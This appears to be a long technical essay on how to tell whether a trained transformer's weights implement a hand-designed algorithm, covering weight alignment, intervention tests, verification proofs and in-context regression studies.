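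The argument does not cover approximate agreement, which is all that a computer can observe. The functions 0 and 0.000001 × e^x differ by less than a millionth for every negative x, but at x = 20 they differ by about 485. The argument also does not apply to text, because the token sequences up to a given length form a finite set of separate points in the space of embeddings and so contain no ball. Two transformers can agree on every permitted token sequence and still be different functions, just as sin(πx) is zero at every whole number but nonzero everywhere between them. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) face the same limit in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where they extend a model's scores analytically from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. They treat the extended values as an additional assumption, because the finite set of symbolic inputs does not determine them.

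The argument suggests also testing both models on vectors that are not the embedding of any token, such as ordinary embeddings with noise added. If the outputs then differ by more than rounding error, the models are not reparameterisations of each other, even if they agree closely on text. The row-shifted version of the previous-token head would fail this test, because the shift leaves the output unchanged only when the entries of each input vector add up to 1.

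### Comparing weights after alignment

The weights determine the output on every input, so comparing them directly avoids having to sample inputs. The comparison is meaningful only after removing the freedom described in the previous section. The steps below compare one attention layer in two models, A and B, that have the same width and number of heads and no rotary encoding. Steps 2, 3 and 5 come from the alignment algorithm of Tran and colleagues, and step 4 allows for models that use different coordinates in the residual stream. The size of a matrix M, written ‖M‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

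1. Put both models in the same standard form. Fold the learned scales and biases of the normalisation into the neighbouring matrices, and fold any constant that divides the scores into W_Q.
2. For every head, form the query-key matrix M = W_Q W_K^T and the value-output matrix N = W_V W_O. This removes the free matrices inside the head.
3. If the entries of every input vector add up to the same number, subtract from each row of M its own mean. This removes the row shift.
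4. Rotate A into B's coordinates. Run both models on the same texts and collect the vectors that enter the layer as the rows of X_A and X_B. Compute the singular value decomposition X_A^T X_B = P S Q^T, and set G = P Q^T, which is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings X_A G closest to X_B. Replace each M and N of model A by G^T M G and G^T N G.
5. Match the heads. For head i of A and head j of B, compute the cost ‖M_i − M_j‖² + ‖N_i − N_j‖². The Hungarian algorithm, available in standard numerical libraries, finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. If the models may differ in scale, divide each matrix by its size before computing the costs.
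6. Correct the scale. For each matched pair, multiply the entries of M_A and M_B position by position and add up the products, then divide by ‖M_B‖². The result, c, is the factor that brings c M_B closest to M_A.
7. Report c and the relative error ‖M_A − c M_B‖ / ‖M_A‖, and do the same for N.

Before step 3 and any scaling, the relative error between the position block of the previous-token head and its row-shifted version is about 7.1, or 710%. Subtracting the row means in step 3 reduces the error to exactly zero.

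The scale factor in step 6 is not part of the symmetry group, because doubling a query-key matrix makes the attention sharper. If c = 2, the two heads rank positions the same way, but one concentrates more strongly on the top position.

Many papers report cosine similarity instead of relative error. With the best scale factor, a cosine similarity of s corresponds to a relative error of sqrt(1 − s²), so a similarity of 0.99 means an error of 14%, and 0.9 means 44%. Because the recipe fits a rotation, a pairing and a scale, it finds some resemblance even between unrelated models. Two extra runs help interpret the result. One compares a pair of unrelated models, and the other compares a model with a randomly reparameterised copy of itself, for which the error should be close to zero.

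A designed model and a trained one often have different widths, so no rotation can match their streams. We can instead compare X_A M_A X_A^T with X_B M_B X_B^T, where the rows of each X are one model's vectors for the same list of tokens and positions. The entries of these products are attention scores, which do not depend on the coordinates of the stream. Weights that only ever multiply zeros do not affect this comparison either, but its result holds only for the vectors tested.

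Tran and colleagues also wanted to align the four separate matrices of each head, so that they could average the weights of two models. For each matched pair of heads, they searched for the matrix U that brings the queries and keys of one head closest to those of the other, starting from the best rotation and improving it by gradient descent. To judge the result, they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the model's error rises along a straight line from one set of weights to the other.

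They tested this on six-layer models with four heads per layer, in which they reinitialised and retrained only the first attention layer. Matching the heads alone left 41–96% of the barrier measured without alignment. Adding the best rotation reduced this to 10–16%, and gradient descent to 7–12%. When they retrained entire models on large datasets, however, the barrier remained, even though they tried many head orders and random seeds. They note that there is generally no way to prove that an alignment is the best possible one.

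A small relative error on both products is strong evidence that two heads do the same thing, because it limits how much their scores can differ on any input of a given size. A large error is weaker evidence that they differ, because it may also come from a poor alignment or from differences that never affect real inputs. Even a small relative error needs checking when scores are large. A 1% error in a score of 100 is one point, which changes the ratio between two positions' attention by a factor of 2.7. This is negligible if the top score leads by 50, but not if two scores are nearly tied.

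### An everyday case: TransformerLens

Many researchers routinely carry out the first step of the recipe when they load a model in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models. The documentation of its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module lists several transformations that make weights easier to interpret, most of which are reparameterisations.

The main one folds LayerNorm into the next layer. Let z be a vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean of its entries and divided by their standard deviation, D the diagonal matrix of the learned scales, and b the learned bias. If the next layer has the matrix W and the bias B, then:

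```
(z D + b) W + B = z (D W) + (b W + B)
```

The library can therefore replace W with D W and B with b W + B, and drop the scales and the bias from LayerNorm. LayerNorm still divides by the standard deviation, because no fixed matrix can reproduce that division.

TransformerLens also subtracts means from the matrices that write to the residual stream, as in the SliceGPT conversion. According to its source code, this amounts to deleting one direction of the residual space. Two further steps centre the final matrix and move the value biases into the output bias.

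These steps don't change the predicted probabilities, but they do change the matrices that researchers plot. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens applies the folding and centring only if the user turns on a compatibility mode, whereas the older loading method, now deprecated, applied them automatically. Two heatmaps of the same head can therefore look different just because researchers used different versions of the library.

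### Intervening on internal states

Intervention tests cover the steps between input and output, which output tests leave out. They are also useful when two models spread the same procedure over different components, which makes their weights hard to compare. The experimenter runs a model on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state from another input, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the model follows the proposed procedure.

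On the input abba, the previous-token head passes b to the fourth position, and on abab it passes a. If we copy the head's output at the fourth position from the second run into the first, all later layers should behave as if the preceding token had been a. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted result. To compare two models, we make the same swaps in both, at the place where each model seems to hold the variable, and check whether they respond alike.

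A perfect score shows that a particular part of the state behaves like a particular variable of the design on the inputs tried, which may not be enough to conclude that the model follows the design. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such evidence singles out one explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, so the researchers could ask which gates the network used and where.

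They found that the answer was far from unique. They tried two candidate algorithms, and both achieved perfect intervention accuracy, with 159 different ways of assigning their variables to neurons. They also searched in the other direction, starting with the 85 circuits within the network that compute XOR on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first method and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but did not make the explanation unique.

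These were tiny networks without attention, and many of the circuits overlap, so the circuit counts do not carry over to language models. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size alone does not solve the problem. A perfect score when comparing a trained model with a design therefore does not rule out a rival procedure. It is better to choose swaps that would have different effects under the rival procedures. To test the two sorting procedures, one could swap internal states between two sequences that contain the same tokens in a different order. Swapping the counts should have no effect because they are the same in both sequences, whereas swapping the target positions should send tokens to the wrong places.

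In March 2026, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva proposed another way to avoid the problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They ask whether two models share a procedure without first identifying it, and they compare families of models instead of individual circuits. They treat two procedures as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

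The method first creates variants of each model by changing or removing components that do not contribute to the behaviour, so the variants should still follow the original procedure. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one model's internal vectors into another's, in both directions. Each round counts how many of the two models are at least as close to their own variant as to the other model. If the two models share a procedure, each should be counted about half the time, which gives an average count of one per round. If they don't, both should always be counted, which gives two. The final score, called congruity, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

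Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 model variants for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how closely the procedures were related.

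They then used pretrained GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. In the task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Earlier studies found that the GPT-2 models solve this with one circuit and the Pythia models with another. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexplained exceptions, scoring higher than expected against GPT-2 models.

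This is good evidence that the method can tell some procedures apart without matching individual weights. Its main weakness for comparing learned and designed weights is its use of a linear map. A linear map can turn a one-hot position into a single number, but it cannot do the reverse when there are more than two positions. The method could therefore classify the compressed sorting model of Lindner and colleagues as different from the original, even though the compression plausibly changed only the encoding. The variants for the pretrained models also depended on earlier work to identify which components were unimportant.

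### Proving a bound for all inputs

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, but such proofs are generally hard to find. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different top answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Proofs about particular models therefore use those models' structure.

Gross and colleagues did this for 151 of the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, each with one attention head. When they multiplied the query-key matrix by the embeddings on both sides, the largest singular value of the result was about 7,800 and the next was about 13. The matrix therefore did almost nothing except give larger numbers higher scores. An increase of 1 in a number multiplied its attention by about 3.4. The value-output matrix then copied the attended number, completing a head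 that a person could easily have designed by hand.

The researchers turned this explanation into proofs by assuming that everything it left out takes its worst possible value. The more of the explanation a proof used, the less computation it needed, but the weaker its guarantee became:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | about 141 trillion |
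| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Also use the rule that attention grows with the number | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The middle proof uses a convexity property of softmax attention. If the model is right on certain simple sequences built from the numbers in a longer list, it must also be right on the list itself. All these figures measure accuracy, but they also give a minimum for how often the model agrees with a correct design. Such a design is right on every input, so a trained model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% must agree with it on at least 95.31% of inputs.

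The last guarantee is far below the true accuracy because the proof must assume that small unexplained errors in different matrices all combine in the most harmful way. In practice they mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument to rule it out. Some of their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero. The guarantees were generally tighter for models that followed the single rule more exactly, so the tightness of a guarantee also measures how well an explanation fits the weights.

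A person had to write each of these proofs for a specific kind of model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors at many layers into one shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

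Other researchers prove that two networks agree across a region of inputs instead of comparing overall accuracy. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join two networks so that they read the same input, then use existing verification software to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen amount everywhere in the region. Their second network is a circuit taken from the first, but the same method would suit a learned and a designed model. On image classifiers, circuits found by standard sampling methods stopped agreeing with the full network after tiny changes to the input.

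Attention makes verification harder, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes to softmax and to the products of two varying quantities, such as a query and a key. Verifiers usually compute an interval for each score and then bound the softmax output. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved that the worst case always puts each score at one end of its interval, and that only a short list of combinations of endpoints needs checking. This bound is the tightest that the intervals alone allow.

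The previous-token head shows how such a bound works. Suppose the designed scores for the fourth position are 0, 0, 10 and 0, and we know that a learned head's scores are always within 0.5 of these. In the worst case, the third position has a score of 9.5 and the others have 0.5. Its share of the attention is then:

```
1 / (1 + 3 e^(-9)) ≈ 0.9996
```

The learned head therefore copies almost exactly the same token as the designed one on every input for which the intervals hold. Such narrow intervals are hard to find, especially in deep models, where the uncertainty grows from layer to layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids some of this growth by approximating the whole stack of layers once around a given input. It extends an observation about a model's internal mechanism from one input to a bounded neighbourhood around it, in transformers as large as pretrained models.

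Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, comes closest to a proof that a transformer matches a written program. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, a solver verified small circuits for two tasks, one of which was closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. Each task had 128 possible inputs. At the scale of GPT-2, Somani could not find and verify a circuit in the trained model. Somani then replaced softmax with a simpler function, removed the normalisation, substituted a short program for the learned attention scores and retrained only the parts attached to that program. The resulting circuit provably chose the same one of two quotation marks as the reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. This proof applies to a partly designed model, and it assumes exact fractions, whereas the software that runs the model rounds. Because of this rounding, Somani also ran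 every input to the small circuits in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

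## The first view: learned weights match the design once corrected

Supporters of the first view hold that trained models often learn the designed procedure, and that people miss this because they compare the wrong matrices. They argue for comparing the combined query-key and value-output matrices instead of the four separate ones, and correcting any scale that is still free. The best-known case is *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which designs an attention layer for a small regression task, trains another from scratch and compares the two.

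### A step of gradient descent in one layer

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that models do it by running a learning algorithm inside their layers, and tested the idea on linear regression. Each sequence contains N examples, each a row of numbers x_i with a target y_i = x_i · w, where w is a hidden row of numbers that is fixed within a sequence but differs between sequences. The sequence ends with a query x_q, and the model has to predict its missing target, x_q · w.

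Gradient descent solves such a problem by starting from a guess for w, here zero, and moving it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The size of the move depends on a learning rate η:

```
error:                 L(w) = 1/(2N) Σ (x_i · w - y_i)²
gradient at w = 0:     -(1/N) Σ y_i x_i
guess after one step:  w_1 = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i
prediction:            x_q · w_1 = (η/N) Σ (x_q · x_i) y_i
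```

The last line already looks like attention. Each example contributes its target y_i, weighted by a dot product between the query and the example's input. Only the softmax is missing, so the design uses linear attention, which leaves the softmax out and multiplies the values by the raw scores. Each example's position holds the row (x_i, y_i), and the query's position holds (x_q, 0). The two designed products are:

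```
query-key matrix       value-output matrix
   I   0                  0     0
   0   0                  0   -η/N
```

Here I is an identity matrix with the same dimension as x. The query-key matrix compares inputs without using targets, while the value-output matrix scales a target and subtracts it from the target slot of the attending position. The query's target slot then holds the negative of the prediction, so a final step multiplies it by −1.

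The minus sign allows layers to be stacked. The layer also updates the examples, replacing each target y_i with y_i − x_i · w_1, the error that remains after the step. A second copy of the layer can then take another step on these errors.

Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target −1, and the query is (1, 1). Both scores are 1. With η = 2, the factor η/N is 1, the layer writes −(2 − 1) = −1, and the prediction is 1, which is exactly right because w = (2, −1). One step is enough here because the two inputs have length 1 and are at right angles. With random inputs, one step usually moves the prediction only part of the way to the correct value.

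Von Oswald and colleagues note that "the construction is not unique", because only the two products have to match. In linear attention, but not in softmax attention, one can also multiply the query-key matrix by any nonzero number s and divide the value-output matrix by s without changing the output.

### The trained layer

In the main experiments, each sequence had 10 examples, each input had 10 numbers between −1 and 1, and each target was a single number. Every training step used 2,048 new sequences, and training minimized only the squared error on the query. The design has one adjustable number, its learning rate, which the researchers set to the value that worked best on 10,000 sequences.

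They then ran both layers on 10,000 further sequences and compared their predictions and sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each entry of the query. Both predictions are linear in the query, so each layer's sensitivities are the w it has inferred from the examples. Over five training runs, the two layers' predictions and sensitivities matched almost perfectly.

Two different procedures could still produce such similar outputs, so the researchers compared the weights. To fix the free scale s, they divided the learned query-key matrix by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the value-output matrix by the same number. After this correction, the learned products visually resembled the designed ones. The researchers also averaged the trained and designed products entry by entry, and the resulting layer had the same error as the two originals. Averaging two unrelated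 solutions normally makes a worse model. Tran and colleagues measured this effect, called a loss barrier, when they aligned attention heads.

Only 121 of the 242 entries in the two products can affect the prediction. The query's target slot holds a zero, so the last row of the query-key matrix has no effect, and only the last column of the value-output matrix reaches the slot where the model's prediction appears. The other entries probably stayed near zero because the initial weights were tiny, so their agreement with the design is weaker evidence than it looks. The 121 entries that matter are much better evidence, because training turned a block of 100 of them into a multiple of the identity matrix and brought 20 others close to zero.

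The match also held on inputs unlike the training data. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs or scaled up the hidden w, the trained layer and the design lost accuracy in the same way. For wide inputs, a learning rate tuned to the range from −1 to 1 is too large, so the step overshoots. The two layers also agreed on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which appeared in training.

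The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it to act only once. With full updates, the error quickly diverged for both the trained layer and the hand-designed one. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both errors fell steadily and identically for 50 steps. Together with the match in the products, this is strong evidence that the single layer had learned the design.

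### Where the match weakens

The plain design fails with two layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies the same layer twice, and it did better than two steps of gradient descent. Its value-output matrix had an additional block on the diagonal:

```
value-output matrix
  -γI     0
   0    -η/N
```

With this block, each layer also changes the inputs, replacing x_m by x_m − γ Σ (x_m · x_n) x_n. This shrinks the examples most along the directions in which they vary most. A variation of λ along one direction becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, variations of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent works faster when the variations are more equal, because one learning rate has to suit all directions. Von Oswald and colleagues call the modified algorithm GD++. It matched the two-layer model's outputs, and averaging its weights with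 the trained ones again did not hurt performance.

A design amended to fit the trained model supports the first view less strongly than one that fits unchanged. Still, the amendment adds only one number, γ. Its values read from trained weights fell from 0.179 with 10 examples to 0.029 with 100, as one would expect when the sum grows with every example.

For the five-layer model, which has separate weights in each layer, the researchers had to tune η and γ separately for every layer. GD++ then reproduced the model's outputs almost perfectly, but averaging its weights with the trained ones increased the error, except in some training runs. A change of scale in one layer can be offset in another layer, and the simple correction does not account for this. The averaging may therefore have failed because the weights were poorly aligned, but until someone finds a better correction, the evidence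 for the five-layer model mostly concerns its behaviour.

Softmax causes a different difficulty. For small scores, e^s is roughly 1 + s, so a softmax head adds an unwanted constant to every score. A single trained softmax head could not match one step of gradient descent. Two heads came much closer, because one can subtract the other's constant:

```
(1 + s_1) - (1 + s_2) = s_1 - s_2
```

The trained weights showed this correction. When each head's query-key matrix was scaled by what that head writes, the two matrices had off-diagonal entries of nearly equal size and opposite sign, and their sum was almost diagonal. Inspecting either head alone would not have revealed the design. Even the two-headed layer had a somewhat higher error than gradient descent and aligned with it less closely than linear attention did. Adding LayerNorm also weakened the match.

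The design also assumes that an input and its target share a position, which is not true of text. When the researchers gave inputs and targets separate positions, a two-layer model eventually matched the accuracy of one step of gradient descent. Just before that, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring position, apparently to copy each target next to its input. The first layer needed softmax to learn this.

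### Proofs that the design is optimal

The match in a few training runs could have been luck, but in 2023 two groups proved that it was not for a single linear layer. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, derived the weights that give the lowest possible average error. They assumed that the inputs come from a normal distribution, possibly with more variation in some directions than in others, and that w comes from a standard normal distribution.

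One optimum has the designed form with a single change. In place of the identity, the query-key matrix contains a block A that treats each direction of variation separately. If the inputs have d dimensions with variances λ_1 to λ_d, and there are n examples, A multiplies direction i by:

```
a_i = 1 / ( (n+1)/n · λ_i + (λ_1 + ... + λ_d)/n )
```

When all variances are 1, every a_i equals n/(n + d + 1), and A is a multiple of the identity, as in the original design. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, the multiple is about 0.48, so the best layer takes a small step. When the variances differ, the layer takes a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which moves further along directions where the data vary little. With 20 examples in two dimensions and variances of 1 and 0.25, the a_i are about 0.90 and 3.08.

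So the right design depends on the training data. Someone who expected the identity matrix could see these unequal factors and wrongly conclude that the model had learned something else. If the main directions of variation are tilted relative to the coordinate axes, A is not even diagonal.

Training might get stuck before it reaches the optimum, because the error is not a convex function of the weights. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a global minimum in this setting from a suitable random start. According to Ahn and colleagues, this minimum has the same structure as the one they found.

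Zhang and colleagues also showed that the trained layer fails when the distribution of the inputs changes. With many examples, A is close to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the training inputs. Doubling every input then makes the covariance of the examples four times as large but leaves A the same, so the inferred w is about four times too large. A person who can read the weights can predict this error before running the model. In the experiments, larger transformers with softmax performed better under such changes, so this matrix alone can't describe what they do.

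The proofs are weaker for deeper models. Ahn and colleagues proved that the family of designs with A proportional to the inverse covariance contains points where the gradient is arbitrarily close to zero. They did not prove that these points are optimal, and they showed that the error can have several critical points. In an experiment with three layers, five-dimensional inputs and 20 examples, they measured how far each learned block was from a multiple of the identity, using the relative error from the previous section.

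To test for the inverse covariance, Ahn and colleagues multiplied each learned block on both sides by the square root of the covariance matrix, which turns a correct block into a multiple of the identity. Over five runs, the transformed blocks moved closer to a multiple of the identity during training, while the raw blocks stayed about as far from one as before. The models had therefore learned preconditioned rather than plain gradient descent. However, the researchers had fixed every other part of the weights in the designed form, so the experiment tested only whether training fills in the free block correctly. In a second experiment, they also trained the block that changes the inputs, and it converged towards a multiple of the identity, as in GD++.

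### Reading an algorithm from the products

More recent work has reversed the procedure and started from the trained weights. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear transformers to fill in a missing corner of a matrix:

```
A  C
B  D      (the model sees A, B and C and has to predict D)
```

Regression is the special case in which A holds the example inputs, B their targets, C the query and D the prediction. In the main experiments, A was 18 by 18 and D was 2 by 2.

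The researchers first removed heads and found that one per layer was nearly as good as eight. They then computed the two products, set small entries to zero and grouped the others into a few distinct values, checking after each simplification that the model still worked. In every layer the query-key matrix was almost diagonal, with one repeated value for the columns of A and zeros for the others. The value-output matrix was almost diagonal too, with one value for each group of columns. A layer thus came down to three numbers, and multiplying out the attention formula gives its update:

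```
A ← A - ηρ A A^T A        C ← C - γρ A A^T C
B ← B - ηρ B A^T A        D ← D - γρ B A^T C
```

Here ρ is one over the square of A's largest singular value, η is about 1, and γ is about 1.9. The rule's results stayed close to the model's internal state after every layer, with an average squared difference per entry below 0.0006. Replacing the learned scales with these constants changed the predictions by less than the model's own error.

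The same pattern appeared when Lutz and colleagues averaged the products over 10 training runs. They had to align the signs first, because a linear head computes the same function when both products change sign, so the products could have cancelled out in a plain average. But averages can also mislead. In another version of the experiment, they limited the head size to 5. The main block of each product then had rank 5 and looked like a random projection, which compresses the 18 columns to 5 dimensions. Averaged over 10 runs, however, the block was close to the identity, which has rank 18. No single model had learned a matrix like that, so an averaged heatmap should always come with examples from individual runs.

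In the regression case the rule is the same as GD++, but Lutz and colleagues object to calling it gradient descent, because gradient descent searches for a parameter such as w and the model was given no information that a parameter existed. They argue that the repeated update of A is closer to the Newton–Schulz method, a classical way to invert a matrix by repeated multiplication. The dispute shows a limit of the first view. Matching products can settle which arithmetic a layer performs, but people can still disagree about which algorithm it amounts to.

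### Measuring distance from a predicted family

Learned weights can partly match the design. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a learned matrix belongs to the design and how much to a shortcut. The task is to decide which pairs of points in a network are connected by some path. The input is an adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two points are directly linked and, in this version, along the diagonal.

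The model is a disentangled transformer, a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output in its own block instead of adding it to the existing contents. It also learns the query-key matrix directly, so there are no factors W_Q and W_K to correct for. It sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of points instead of using softmax.

In the design, every query-key matrix is the identity. Attention multiplies the stored matrix by its transpose and then by itself, which turns an adjacency matrix A into A³. An entry of A³ is positive exactly when a path of at most three links joins the two points. Each additional layer triples the reach, so L layers handle paths of up to 3^L links. Ye and colleagues proved that no model of this type with non-negative weights can be correct on all networks with longer paths.

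They also derived what the weights must look like if a layer treats all points alike, whatever their labels. With non-negative weights, each block of the query-key matrix must have the form aI + bJ, where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of all ones. In a network with 8 points, the first layer's matrix has 256 entries in four blocks, so eight numbers determine all 256. The I part carries out the designed algorithm. The J part uses only the number of links each point has, so it predicts that two well-connected points are connected to each other. This often works on random networks but fails on two separate dense clusters.

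Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on random networks with 8 points, without restricting its weights. They found the closest matrix of the predicted form and computed how much each part contributed to the sum of squared entries. For example, a block with 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere is I + 0.1J. Its squared entries add up to 10.24, with 86% from the I part and 14% from the J part.

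The learned matrix came close to the predicted form, as did those of models with two and three layers. The J part's share rose and then fell during training but did not disappear. When the researchers trained only on networks whose paths were short enough for the model to handle, the J part's share stayed very small and the I part's reached nearly 100%. Models trained on varying mixtures made perfect predictions on unfamiliar chain-shaped networks once the I part's share exceeded about 90%.

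This result is more informative than "match" or "no match". The first model had learned both the design and a shortcut, and the size of the J part was a sign of the errors it would make. A standard two-layer transformer also generalised better when its training data was restricted in the same way, but that test measured only its predictions, so it doesn't show that the design appears in its weights.

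### Did the researchers choose convenient cases?

All these studies use simplified models, and the tasks suit the designs. Linear regression has a simple optimum that one linear layer can express, and the sequences are already in the format the design needs. Models trained on bracket matching, by contrast, do not match their design. Von Oswald and colleagues expected to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

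Two other findings give some reason to think that the results extend further. Ahn and colleagues cite their own related work, in which common optimisers behaved much the same on linear transformers doing regression as on practical transformers learning language. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that both products are nearly multiples of the identity in trained vision transformers with softmax. This finding shows that simple products occur in practical models, but not that those models perform gradient descent.

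Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) make the most direct challenge in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They distinguish the claim that some weights, designed or trained for the purpose, make a transformer perform gradient descent from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The regression studies support the first claim, but their models were trained on millions of in-context regression sequences, whereas a language model learns to predict text and acquires in-context learning along the way. This objection seems right, and a better match in the regression models would not answer it.

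Shen and colleagues also argue that real weights are not sparse enough to match the design. If the designed W_Q and W_K were scaled up to the 4,096-number vectors of the language model LLaMA, more than 99.99% of their entries would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This objection is weak because it considers W_Q and W_K separately, and both can lose their zeros without changing the head's function.

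Rank would be a better basis for the objection. The scaled-up design needs a query-key matrix of rank 4,096, far more than the usual head size allows, so a language model could at most implement a compressed version or spread the work over many heads. A compressed version might look like the narrow heads of Lutz and colleagues, which learned random projections.

Another difficulty is the factor η/N in the design, which depends on the number of examples and is infinite when there are none. Von Oswald and colleagues could build it into the weights because N was fixed. Softmax would partly solve this, since it divides by a total that is close to the number of positions when scores are small. Shen and colleagues also observed that the language model GPT-J kept its ability to classify news from examples while its weights steadily changed during part of training. They conclude that a single set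 of designed weights cannot explain the ability. Some of that change may have left the products unchanged, but they are right that an explanation would have to cover a family of weights.

Their strongest argument concerns outputs, so correcting the weights cannot answer it. Gradient descent on a batch sums the examples' contributions, so their order does not matter. Language models do respond to the order of examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in 10 different orders and found that its sensitivity to order differed from that of gradient descent. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning in such models and batch gradient descent. An approximate equivalence remains possible, because a causal mask gives earlier and later examples different roles, and the regression models had no such mask.

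## The second view: training finds other solutions

The trained regression layer differed from its design by little more than a scale factor. Supporters of the second view consider such cases exceptions. They argue that a task usually has many solutions with different intermediate steps, and that training typically finds one that no rotation or rescaling can turn into the solution a person would write down.

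### Undoing a permutation

Alur and colleagues provide the clearest example, because they designed weights for a task and then trained the same architecture on it. The model receives a shuffled sequence and a description of the shuffle, and must restore the original order. For example, if the original is "cat" and the shuffle is 3, 1, 2, the shuffled word has the third letter first, then the first letter, then the second. Positions 1 to 3 of the input hold the numbers 3, 1 and 2, and positions 4 to 6 hold the letters t, c and a.

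In matrix form, the shuffle is a permutation matrix P, which has one row per number and a single 1 in each row. If the rows of Y are the original items, the shuffled sequence is Y_P = P Y. The inverse of a permutation matrix is its transpose, so the correct answer is Y = P^T Y_P.

The model is a disentangled transformer with two attention layers of one head each. It has no feed-forward layers and no causal mask. For a sequence of d items, every position starts with a vector made of three parts, each d numbers long:

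```
                              part 1     part 2     part 3
upper positions (1 to d)        P          I          0
lower positions (d+1 to 2d)    Y_P         0          I
```

Part 1 is the content, and parts 2 and 3 encode the position in one-hot form. The first layer's query-key matrix therefore consists of 3 by 3 blocks. Apart from a large constant factor, the two versions are:

```
     designed          learned (approximately)
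     0  0  0                 0  0  0
     0  0  0                 0  0  I
     0  I  0                 0  0  0
```

A block's row refers to a part of the attending position's vector, and its column to a part of the attended position's vector. In the design, the identity block makes each lower position attend to its counterpart in the upper half, so position 4 attends to 1, 5 to 2 and 6 to 3. This copies the permutation to the rows that hold the shuffled sequence. In the learned matrix, the upper positions attend to the lower ones, which copies the shuffled sequence to the permutation's rows. After the first layer, the positions in the example hold:

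```
                  designed               learned
positions 1-3     3,   1,   2            3+t, 1+c, 2+a
positions 4-6     t+3, c+1, a+2          t,   c,   a
```

The positions that copy nothing useful get an even average of the whole input, which the table leaves out.

The second layer works with vectors of six parts, because a disentangled transformer appends each layer's output to the existing vector. Part 4 now holds the content that the first layer copied. The second query-key matrix has 6 by 6 blocks, and only its second row of blocks matters here:

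```
                  part 1  part 2  part 3  part 4  part 5  part 6
designed             0       0       0       I       0       0
learned (approx.)    I       0       0       0       0       0
```

In both versions, an upper position uses its own index to search for a matching number. Position 1, for example, searches for the number 1. In the design, it finds that number in the copied content at position 5, whose original content is the letter c. In the trained model, it finds the number in the original content of position 2, where the first layer has copied the letter c. Positions 2 and 3 find a and t in the same way, so both versions restore "cat".

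The trained model also puts the result in a different part of the vector. Each vector has 12 parts after the second layer. The design leaves the answer in part 7, while the trained model's output matrix reads part 10.

Alur and colleagues trained the model with d = 10 on random sequences of zeros and ones, for 65,536 steps of 1,024 sequences each. Its squared error fell to about 0.00015. Guessing one half for every entry gives an error of about 2.5, since each of the ten entries in a row contributes 0.25. A model with a causal mask never improved on this guess, consistent with their proof that no masked model of this type can solve the task at any depth.

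### Why realignment cannot remove this difference

Refactoring cannot explain the mismatch, because a disentangled transformer learns its query-key matrices directly. The attention patterns also differ on every input, because the learned and hand-designed weights copy in opposite directions in the first layer. This difference rules out any other exact reparameterisation.

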